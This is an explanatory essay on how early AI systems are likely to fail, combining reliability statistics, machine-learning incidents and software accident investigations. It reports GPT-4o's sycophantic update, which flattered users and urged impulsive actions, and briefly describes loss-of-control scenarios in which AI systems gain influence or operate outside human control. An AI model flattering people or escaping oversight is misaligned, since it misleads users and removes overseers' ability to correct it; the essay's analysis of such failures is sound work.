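# How early AI systems are likely to break: the evidence from software, machine learning and AI agents

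## What counts as a bug in an AI system, and what is being predicted

Software engineers, accident investigators and machine-learning researchers have all recorded how ambitious computer systems fail. People trying to predict the failures of the first very capable AI systems draw on those records because these AI systems are new or do not exist yet. They want to know how often an ambitious new AI system will fail once it is in use, whether anyone will notice, how bad the failures will be, and whether anyone can undo the damage.

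### Four quantities

Frequency, detectability, severity (how much harm a failure does once it happens) and recoverability are separate quantities, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

Suppose a firm gets 10,000 supplier invoices a month, averaging $20,000 each, and can choose between two AI systems to pay them. The cautious system stops with an error message on 300 invoices a month. A clerk pays each of those by hand in five minutes, which takes 25 hours a month and costs $1,000 at $40 an hour. The smooth system fails on only three invoices a month, but it sends those payments to the wrong account and marks them as paid. Nobody notices until the suppliers complain weeks later, and the firm gets back about half of the money. The smooth system fails one-hundredth as often, but its failures cost the firm $30,000 a month, thirty times as much.

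Recoverability can also vary independently of severity. If either system deleted the payments ledger one morning, everybody in the office would know within the hour. A firm with a backup from the previous night would lose a morning's work, but a firm without one might never establish whom it had paid. Because the same deletion can have such different results, recoverability depends partly on the setup around the system.

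To judge how often a system fails, we need to know its exposure, which is the amount of use (hours, miles or tasks) over which failures are counted. A system that misdirects three payments in a month with 10,000 invoices would misdirect 300 in a month with a million invoices, even though its failure rate is the same.

Researchers often fold frequency and severity into one number, which is convenient and loses something. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, do this for agents. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a database, and acting on their results. Their safety score is

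safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

where a violation is a breach of some constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations, and severity runs from 0.25 (low) to 1 (high). An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 40% of its tasks scores 0.9. So does an agent that commits a high-severity one in 10% of them. The formula has no separate term for whether anyone notices or whether anyone can reverse the harm. Rabanser and colleagues keep the score out of their overall average of reliability, because an average would bury an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

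Capability is also distinct from reliability. Capability is what a system can do on a typical or best attempt, and reliability is how dependably it does it across repeated runs and changed conditions. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of their attempts at ten tasks. The steady agent always solves the same seven tasks and always fails the other three, while the erratic agent solves each task seven times out of ten. On its best attempts, the erratic agent is more capable because it can do all ten tasks, but users can't rely on it to complete any given task unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues measure this consistency with (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0.16. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the measure deliberately excludes capability.

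### Faults and failures

Computer engineers have long distinguished a fault, which is a defect in a system, from a failure, which is an occasion when the system does not do what it should because something triggered a fault. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) puts a third term between the two, the error, which is a wrong state inside the system that may or may not reach the user. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) likewise treats a failure as an event and an error as a static condition that can lead to one.

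The distinction matters for prediction because a fault can be latent, meaning that it is present but nothing has triggered it yet. Triggering it may take one particular input. A system with a clean record may therefore have few faults or many latent ones.

A loud failure produces a visible sign, such as a crash or an error message. A silent failure triggers no alarm and its output looks normal, as with the three misdirected payments. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of failure "unsignaled" and use "silent" only for a system that delivers nothing at all. They also grade severity by comparing a failure's harm with the benefit of a working service. A minor failure does harm of roughly the same size as that benefit, and a catastrophic one does harm that is orders of magnitude larger.

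Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's intended function rather than its written description, because the description may itself be wrong. They accept that, as a result, failures can be "subjective and disputable".

### Code, learned behaviour and specification

People use the word "bug" for anything from a divide-by-zero crash to a false belief that a model picked up in training. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines an ML bug about as broadly, as any imperfection that causes a mismatch between existing and required conditions, whether it is in the data, the learning program or the underlying framework. This definition suits testers, who want to catch everything, but is less useful to forecasters because faults in different places come to light in different ways and need different repairs. A fault can be in code, in learned behaviour or in the specification,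 and each kind has a well-documented recent example.

The code example comes from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026. Claude Code is a coding agent, and like every agent it needs a harness, the ordinary software around a model that feeds it input, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. On March 26 Anthropic changed the harness to reduce costs. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the harness was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. The model was unchanged, but a mistake in the harness code cleared its reasoning on every later turn as well. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, several layers of tests and trial use by staff. Engineers took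 over a week to find the cause and shipped a fix on April 10.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unwanted behaviour that a model learned in training, though nobody had written a line telling it to behave that way. After the launch of GPT-5.1, staff found that the model's use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. They traced the habit to a reward signal, one of the scores that steer a model during training, which was designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, the signal scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers that didn't. The reward applied only in the Nerdy setting, but mentions of the creatures rose at nearly the same relative rate outside it. A later model, GPT-5.5, was already in training when staff found the cause, so they added an instruction to the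 company's coding tool to suppress these mentions.

Faults in a specification are harder to see, because the system does what its makers asked. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which navigation apps send drivers down side roads near Los Angeles because the roads are empty. The roads are empty because the authorities have evacuated the area ahead of a wildfire. The traffic data are correct and the route is the fastest, so testing the apps against their specification would not reveal the fault.

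In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Its written rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged flattery, so the fault lay in the rewards, which were the specification that training actually used. Trials with a small number of users went well, roughly as one would expect, since both the trials and the faulty reward measured whether users liked the answers. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday,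 and on Monday the company began a full return to the old version, which took about 24 hours. This quick recovery could not undo whatever people had already done on the model's advice.

Some faults fit more than one of these places. The goblin reward could be called a specification fault, since OpenAI rewarded something it did not want, and only the spread beyond the Nerdy setting clearly comes from what the model learned. Agents are harder to sort because, as *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) points out, they can also fail in coordinating their steps, for instance by misreading a tool's output or acting on outdated information about which files exist. The rough sorting is still useful. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), a survey of research priorities, separates the same jobs: deciding what the system should do,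 building it to do that, and verifying that it does.

People also disagree about whether some of these behaviors are bugs. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), many experts would describe misclassification and varying output as features of machine learning as readily as they would call them bugs. They have a point, because the makers of an image classifier with 95% accuracy know at release that it will get one image in twenty wrong. Each wrong answer is still a failure, whether or not anyone can identify the fault that caused it.

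### How a trained model differs from a written program

A conventional program consists of instructions that programmers can read. A trained model is a very large set of numbers that a training process has adjusted, step by step, until the outputs score well, so when it misbehaves there is no line of code to correct. Developers can change the training data or the rewards and train again. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) treats this as the normal form of repair, with failed test cases often becoming new training data, and it does not treat correctness as an absolute requirement for such models. Developers can still trace some learned faults. OpenAI found the goblin reward by comparing training outputs that contained the creatures with outputs that did not, but the reward was a cause in training, not a defective part that OpenAI could remove from the finished model.

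Output also varies between runs. Some of this variation is deliberate, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and the software usually picks among them at random. Engineers can switch off this randomness by setting the temperature parameter to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, but answers still vary. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, Horace He and colleagues sent an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

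The answers varied because computers round numbers as they add, which makes the order of addition matter. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions, so one user's answer depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. When the researchers rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test a fixed workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. This kind of variation therefore comes from the code around the model, and engineers can remove it if they accept slower output. The variation can also affect accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this happens in models that reason at length, where tiny rounding differences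 early on can grow into different chains of reasoning.

Variation also makes other faults harder to detect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded its models' answers in August and early September 2025. The first complaints were hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback, and the company wrote much the same about the Claude Code complaints of the following spring. Users who get a poor answer from a chatbot tend to try again rather than conclude that something is broken, as they would with a calculator.

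The last difference is that repairs to a model are harder to verify. After retraining, developers can confirm that the bad behaviour is gone only on the inputs they test, and each of those has a huge number of close variants that they did not test. Engineers can't test ordinary software on every input either, but they can read a corrected line, see that it now clears the memory once, and reason about sessions that no one has run. Researchers cannot yet read a model in that way. Tests can miss the effects of even a small change to a model's instructions. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that limited the length of its replies, after several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests, run later, showed a 3% drop on one of them. The difference from ordinary code is a matter of degree, since reviewers also missed the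 memory bug.

Untested inputs matter most when they differ in kind from the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use, and data unlike the training data are called "out of distribution". Arnold and Toner imagine a phone app for spotting skin cancer whose developer trained and field-tested it mainly on data from northern Europe. The app is much less accurate on dark skin, but public health researchers notice only years later, from a rise in late diagnoses among Black patients. Brittleness is a narrower problem, in which performance drops sharply after a small or irrelevant change in the input, such as a rephrased request. Because every copy of a model contains the same numbers, the copies are also vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once because they share a fault.

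### The rival expectations

Some people expect early AI systems to fail often and visibly but do only modest damage, and expect developers to fix the faults before anyone trusts the systems with more responsibility. One version of this view holds that the first general AI will be too buggy to be dangerous. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly concluded that real-world use reveals subtle problems that its tests miss.

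Others expect quiet failures, in which the output looks normal, people come to rely on it, and harm accumulates over many small decisions before anyone adds it up. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes a related way of losing control of AI, in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

Still others fear rare failures too large to recover from. A system might work well for years and then fail once in a way that leaves nobody able to repair it. The Singapore document defines loss of control in similar terms, as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control".

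These expectations could all be true of different faults in the same system, so each quantity needs its own evidence. Reliability theory provides a way to calculate how much failure-free use it takes to show that a failure is rare. Investigators of single accidents can establish how a fault got through and why nobody saw it, but they choose their cases for severity and so learn little about frequency. Studies of many outages provide proportions. Nobody reports a failure that nobody noticed, so to find silent failures, researchers have to compare what deployed models predicted with what then happened.

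Controlled tests let researchers change one condition at a time and know the exposure exactly. Repeated runs of the same task separate reliability from capability, and comparing different models' mistakes provides evidence about common-cause failure. Bug reports and incident records have the great advantage of coming from real use, but they overrepresent obvious failures and seldom record how many tasks succeeded.

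## What reliability theory says about testing and rare failures

Before releasing an AI agent, a developer can run it on thousands of tasks and count the failures. Reliability theory shows that there is a limit to what the developer can conclude from these tests, even if the agent never fails.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose that an agent fails on each task with probability p, and that the tasks are independent, so a failure on one task makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that the agent completes n tasks without failing is then

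(1 − p)ⁿ

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, start from the same model. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

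p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one test in twenty would finish without a failure.

After 10,000 clean tasks, the bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, that result is consistent with up to 300 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but an agent that would fail 69 times a day has an even chance of passing the same test. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 million clean tasks. The same arithmetic applies to the miles a driverless car must cover before anyone can call it safe.

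All of this assumes that the testers notice every failure. Any they miss weaken the evidence from even a large test. Butler and Finelli point out that testers must check whether each answer is correct as well as run the test. If they catch only one failure in ten, the bound rises to 30/n, and the clean test is compatible with 3,000 failures a day.

### Why the rarest failures are out of reach

For some systems, even one failure a day would be far too many. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) takes its main example from civil airliners, which are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems that could fail.

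Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years. One failure is too few to estimate a rate from, so in their worked example the testers wait for three, which takes 10,000 copies 342 years.

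Littlewood and Strigini ask instead what a reasonable person should believe after a clean test. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches a system run for t₀ hours without failing should put the chance of it surviving another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

On its own, a test of 1,000 hours without a failure gives a system even odds of running another 1,000 hours without one, and only about one chance in a thousand of running another million. Anyone much more confident than that must have been confident before the test began. Ladkin (2005) doubts that software developers could ever justify such confidence in advance, since even the best practice leaves about one fault in every few thousand lines of code.

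A developer's track record is one possible justification, but it does not help much. If all n products of a development method have been reliable enough, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product will be too at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11 in 12. Mathematical proof can go further, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may omit something that matters in the real world.

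Extremely reliable software may exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But nobody can know beforehand that a system is this reliable, and regulators have handled that problem in different ways. Aviation guidance of the period set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good engineering practice. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, although it notes how difficult it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that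 way.

An AI agent accumulates exposure far faster than an aircraft does. At a million tasks a day, it completes 3 million in three days. Developers can therefore learn quickly about fairly rare failures, provided that people notice them and the first few do tolerable harm. The 3/n rule is much less reassuring for a failure so severe that it must not happen even once.

### How failures thin out, and which faults remain

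When a system fails, developers usually find the fault, fix it and run the system again. Engineers call the resulting decline in failures reliability growth. Butler and Finelli reproduce data from an experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs at first, on 11% after the first round of fixes and on 0.08% in its sixth version.

Reliability then tends to grow more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. By its 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the average time to the next failure was 289 units. By its 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 units, and the average time to the next failure was 1,054 units. Nearly twelve times as much running time had produced less than a fourfold improvement.

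This happens because some faults cause failures much more often than others, and developers find the frequent ones first. For example, a new agent might have ten faults that each cause a failure once in 1,000 tasks, and another thousand that each cause one once in 10 million. At first the agent fails on about 1% of its tasks. After 10,000 tasks, its developers have almost certainly found and fixed all ten frequent faults, and the failure rate has fallen a hundredfold. If the agent then runs a million tasks a day, it still fails 100 times a day, and each further fix prevents only one failure every ten days.

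Edward Adams of IBM found an extreme case of this pattern in a 1984 study of mainframe software. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Someone with one machine would almost certainly never encounter a particular one of these faults, but it would occur about twice a year across 10,000 machines running day and night. Adams found that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a fairly small number of frequent faults, which turned up early. Fixes also introduced new faults. Once a product had been in use for some hundreds of machine-months, a typical user did better to wait for a problem than to install every available fix. Littlewood and Strigini add that some large systems eventually stop becoming more reliable because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

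A new AI system should therefore fail often at first and improve quickly, as people who expect early systems to break visibly assume. But developers remove faults roughly in order of how often they cause failures that somebody notices. A fault that rarely causes failures can survive for years, even if its first failure would be catastrophic, and a fault that causes failures every day can survive if nobody notices them. Developers can counteract this by searching for dangerous failures, as Littlewood and Strigini recommend, instead of waiting for users to run into them.

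A change of use can also bring the failures back. Derek Jones measured this effect in Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026), using four programs written by AI coding agents. The programs decide whether a set of radar points matches the pattern of an incoming missile. Their original testers scattered the points evenly over a square. Jones reran a million tests on the same programs with the points bunched together in various ways. Three programs failed more often, at up to 3.9 times the original rate, and the fourth failed less often. Whether a program's failure rate rose or fell depended on which mistakes it contained.

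A reliability figure therefore applies to a system only under a particular pattern of use. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for using a figure from one environment to derive the figure for another. When use changes, latent faults that the old users almost never triggered may start to cause frequent failures, and the developers have to begin finding faults again.

### Why backups help less than independence would suggest

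If testing cannot remove the rare faults, one alternative is to run a second system as a backup. Suppose two copies of an agent each fail once in 1,000 runs, and harm occurs only when both fail on the same run. If they fail independently, both fail once in a million runs, or once a day at a million runs a day. If they always fail on the same inputs, both fail 1,000 times a day and the backup is useless. Even if only a tenth of each copy's failures come from a shared fault, both fail together about 100 times a day rather than once.

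Engineers hoped to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write programs from one specification. In N-version programming, a computer runs all the programs on each input and takes the majority's answer. The best-known test of this idea is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities independently wrote programs for the missile-defence problem that Jones later used. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and checked every result against a carefully tested reference program.

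Individually, six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. Students who had never spoken to each other had made the same mistakes. For instance, more than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

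Knight and Leveson had tested only one problem, with short programs written by students, and they did not conclude that N-version programming never works. But they noted that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had made several of the same mistakes as the others. Some advocates of the method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing the experiment.

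Programs can fail together even if their programmers share no misconception, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each of two programs fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program fails on one in 1,000 inputs overall. Both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is again 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give this variation in difficulty as a reason to expect dependent failures even in programs that really are separate.

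Testers can easily miss the dependence, too. Butler and Finelli describe a case in which each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably contain no joint failure. The testers might then assume that the programs fail independently and conclude that the system is hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake, computing the circle through three points when the specification called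 for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the agent or the programming language did not reliably reduce shared failures, and many pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and the average group of three failed on 131, about a third as many. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, also see clear evidence that diverse programs bring some improvement. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million, less than a thousandth of the average program's failures.

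A backup can help more when the system can stop safely. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. Comparing the programs catches any failure that affects only one of them, but misses a wrong answer that both give.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had a broader objection to relying on safety devices. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. In such systems, parts affect each other in ways that designers and operators don't foresee, and steps follow each other too quickly, with too little slack, for people to work out what is happening and intervene. An extra safety device may even make things worse, since it adds more parts that can interact. Perrow drew on the 1979 accident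 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and reactor coolant escaped. A control panel light led operators to think the valve was closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin thought this too pessimistic. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people run dangerous and complicated operations with very few accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping responsibilities and a willingness to let whoever spots a problem act on it, regardless of rank.

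The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which examined the safety record of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to support the optimists, but he found a long series of near misses, some caused by the safety devices themselves. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin instead signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

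Neither theory supplies a failure rate, and a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the 3/n rule, 30 years without an accident are compatible with an accident every ten years. The organisations that La Porte and colleagues admired also had years of practice with equipment they knew well, which a firm deploying the first AI system of its kind will lack. Perrow's argument is more useful as advice about design. For instance, a firm can loosen the coupling by delaying an agent's payments for a day, so that somebody has time to stop them.

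### Do the assumptions hold for trained models?

The 3/n bound assumes independent trials, but trials in tests of AI models are often not independent. A set of 10,000 test tasks may consist of 100 templates with 100 small variations each. If the agent behaves the same way on every variation of a template, the developer has in effect run only 100 trials. The bound is then 3 in 100, and a test with no failures is compatible with up to 30,000 failures a day instead of 300. Most test sets probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Agents that work side by side are not independent either. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model failed together so often that multiplying their separate failure rates was no longer valid. Different language models also share some errors.

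A stable pattern of use is an even less realistic assumption. People try a general-purpose agent on whatever it might be good at, and they tend to give it harder work and wider access as it improves, so the conditions of use move away from those its developers tested. Attackers also do not choose inputs at random. An attacker who finds the right input can trigger a fault every time, even if ordinary users would trigger it only once in a billion tasks. Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability evidence expires when the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change.

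Models of reliability growth usually assume that each fix removes one fault and changes nothing else. This is a simplification even for ordinary software, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. Retraining an AI model carries a greater risk of side effects because it changes parameters that many behaviours depend on, as the spread of the goblin habit in OpenAI's models showed.

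Strictly speaking, n goes back to zero after every retraining. That is probably too harsh, because a new version usually has a lot in common with the old one and some of the old evidence should still count. To decide how much of it should count, Littlewood and Strigini looked for a way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and found that none existed. Suppose a developer releases a new version every week and restarts the count each time. At a million tasks a day, a week without noticeable failures would show that they occur less than about once in 2 million tasks. A fault that causes a catastrophe once in 100 million tasks would take 100 days to appear on average, and by then the developer would have replaced the model fourteen times.

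## What accident investigations of large software systems found

According to reliability theory, rare faults will survive testing, but the theory doesn't cover what happens when an input triggers one. The best sources on that are accident investigators' reports and the post-mortems that companies publish after an outage. They trace single failures from the fault to the damage, and often identify the line of code at fault.

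### Collapse on an unexpected input

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course about 37 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. It carried two identical guidance units, one active and one on standby, both running software taken almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's report, traced the failure to a routine that converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit. The standby unit stopped, and less than a tenth of a second later the active unit stopped for the same reason. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as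 far as they would go, the rocket turned sharply into the airflow, and its boosters tore away.

The routine aligned the guidance unit before lift-off and served no purpose once Ariane 5 was in flight. It kept running only because Ariane 4's engineers had wanted a quick way to restart an interrupted countdown, which they had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but its developers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

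The engineers had looked for this kind of fault and found seven variables that might cause it. They protected four and left three unprotected, because the computer had a workload limit and they believed that those three values would stay small. Nobody checked this belief against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. A ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations, but according to the Inquiry Board, it decided in 1992 to use software stand-ins instead.

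The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023 followed a similar course. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reconstructs it. At 8.32 that morning, the system that prepares flight plans for British controllers received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and searched for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. Eurocontrol, the agency that distributes flight plans in Europe, had added them later. The third candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The software matched it to a DVL in the original plan, which was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, and so calculated that the flight would leave the UK long before it arrived. The system treated this as corrupt data and shut itself down, as it was designed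 to do, to keep false information from reaching the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also shut down, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the system handled 800 in a busy hour, so controllers had to restrict flights. Each time engineers reconnected the system, a message queue sent it the same plan and it stopped again. It was a public holiday, and the engineer who could do a full restart needed an hour and a half to reach the site. Nobody contacted the manufacturer for more than four hours, and its engineers then found the solution in about 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed after six hours. The panel heard of no safety incidents, but the failure disrupted more than 700,000 people's journeys and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

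The system had processed over 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination. Its operator, NATS, had specified that the software must handle duplicate codes, but the supplier's programmers missed the requirement. The first version, from 2018, happened to contain a separate check that would have passed the unusual plan to a human and continued processing the rest. The supplier left that check out when it rewrote the software in 2021. NATS did not learn that the check had existed until June 2024, during further tests.

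CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows, where a crash brings down the whole computer. The software regularly receives small files that describe new methods of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes of 19 July 2024 to a type of file introduced that February. It had 21 fields, but the code that used these files supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for five months because the test files and the first live ones had a wildcard in the last field, which matches anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July a new file had something specific to match in that field. The software tried to read a 21st value, ran past the end of its list in memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike used a program to check each file before release, but the program passed this one because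 it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

New versions of the software itself went through extensive testing, including Microsoft's certification. But the files counted as configuration data, and CrowdStrike released them without first trying them on a small group of customers. Millions of computers crashed, including machines in hospitals, banks and airlines. The company sent out a corrected file within about 80 minutes, but computers that could not start were unable to download it. IT staff had to repair these machines individually, and it took ten days to get about 99% of them back online.

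### Cloudflare's outage, step by step

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a list of features to use, such as particular traits of a request. Because bot operators change tactics quickly, Cloudflare rebuilds this list every five minutes and sends it to every machine on its network.

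Cloudflare (2025) traced its outage of 18 November 2025 to the database query that built the list:

```
SELECT name, type FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features' ORDER BY name;
```

The query retrieves the name and type of every column in a certain table, but does not specify which database the table is in. This had never mattered, because the query returned results only from a database called "default". The underlying data was stored in a second database, "r0", under the same table name. At 11:05 that morning, engineers changed the permissions to make access to r0 explicit, as part of a project to improve security and reliability. The query then returned the columns from both databases, so the list contained duplicates. Restricting the query to "default" would have prevented the duplicates.

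The model normally used about 60 features. To save time, the program that loaded the list reserved memory in advance for up to 200, and the new list exceeded that limit. The program detected the excess and produced an error, but it had no code to handle the error. It used a command called "unwrap", which retrieves a result if there is one and otherwise crashes the program. The program was part of the software that handled customers' traffic, so visitors to their websites saw error pages. In the terms used earlier, this was a fault in code, not in anything the model had learned.

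The first errors appeared at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. Finding the cause took much longer. The permission change was spreading gradually through the database cluster, so the query produced a good or bad list depending on which part it ran on. The network kept failing and recovering, which looked more like an attack than a bug. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time. Engineers stopped the bad lists at 14:24 and restored most traffic six minutes later by sending out an old list. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet outages, listed X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

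The bad list crashed the newer version of the traffic software, but some customers were still on an older version that handled the error differently. The older version kept running and gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people without seeing an error that explained why.

### Damage faster than people can react

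On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which the firm neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the code that counted the shares already bought or sold, and they did not retest Power Peg. Without the count, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. In July 2012 the firm replaced Power Peg with new code that was activated by the same flag, or on/off setting. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and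 nobody checked the installation.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares it had already traded. The firm made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, at about 1,500 trades a second. By the end, it had unintentionally bought $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold $3.15 billion of others.

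Starting an hour and a half before trading opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had set these messages up as alerts and staff did not normally read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. The firm had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. While searching for the problem, its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

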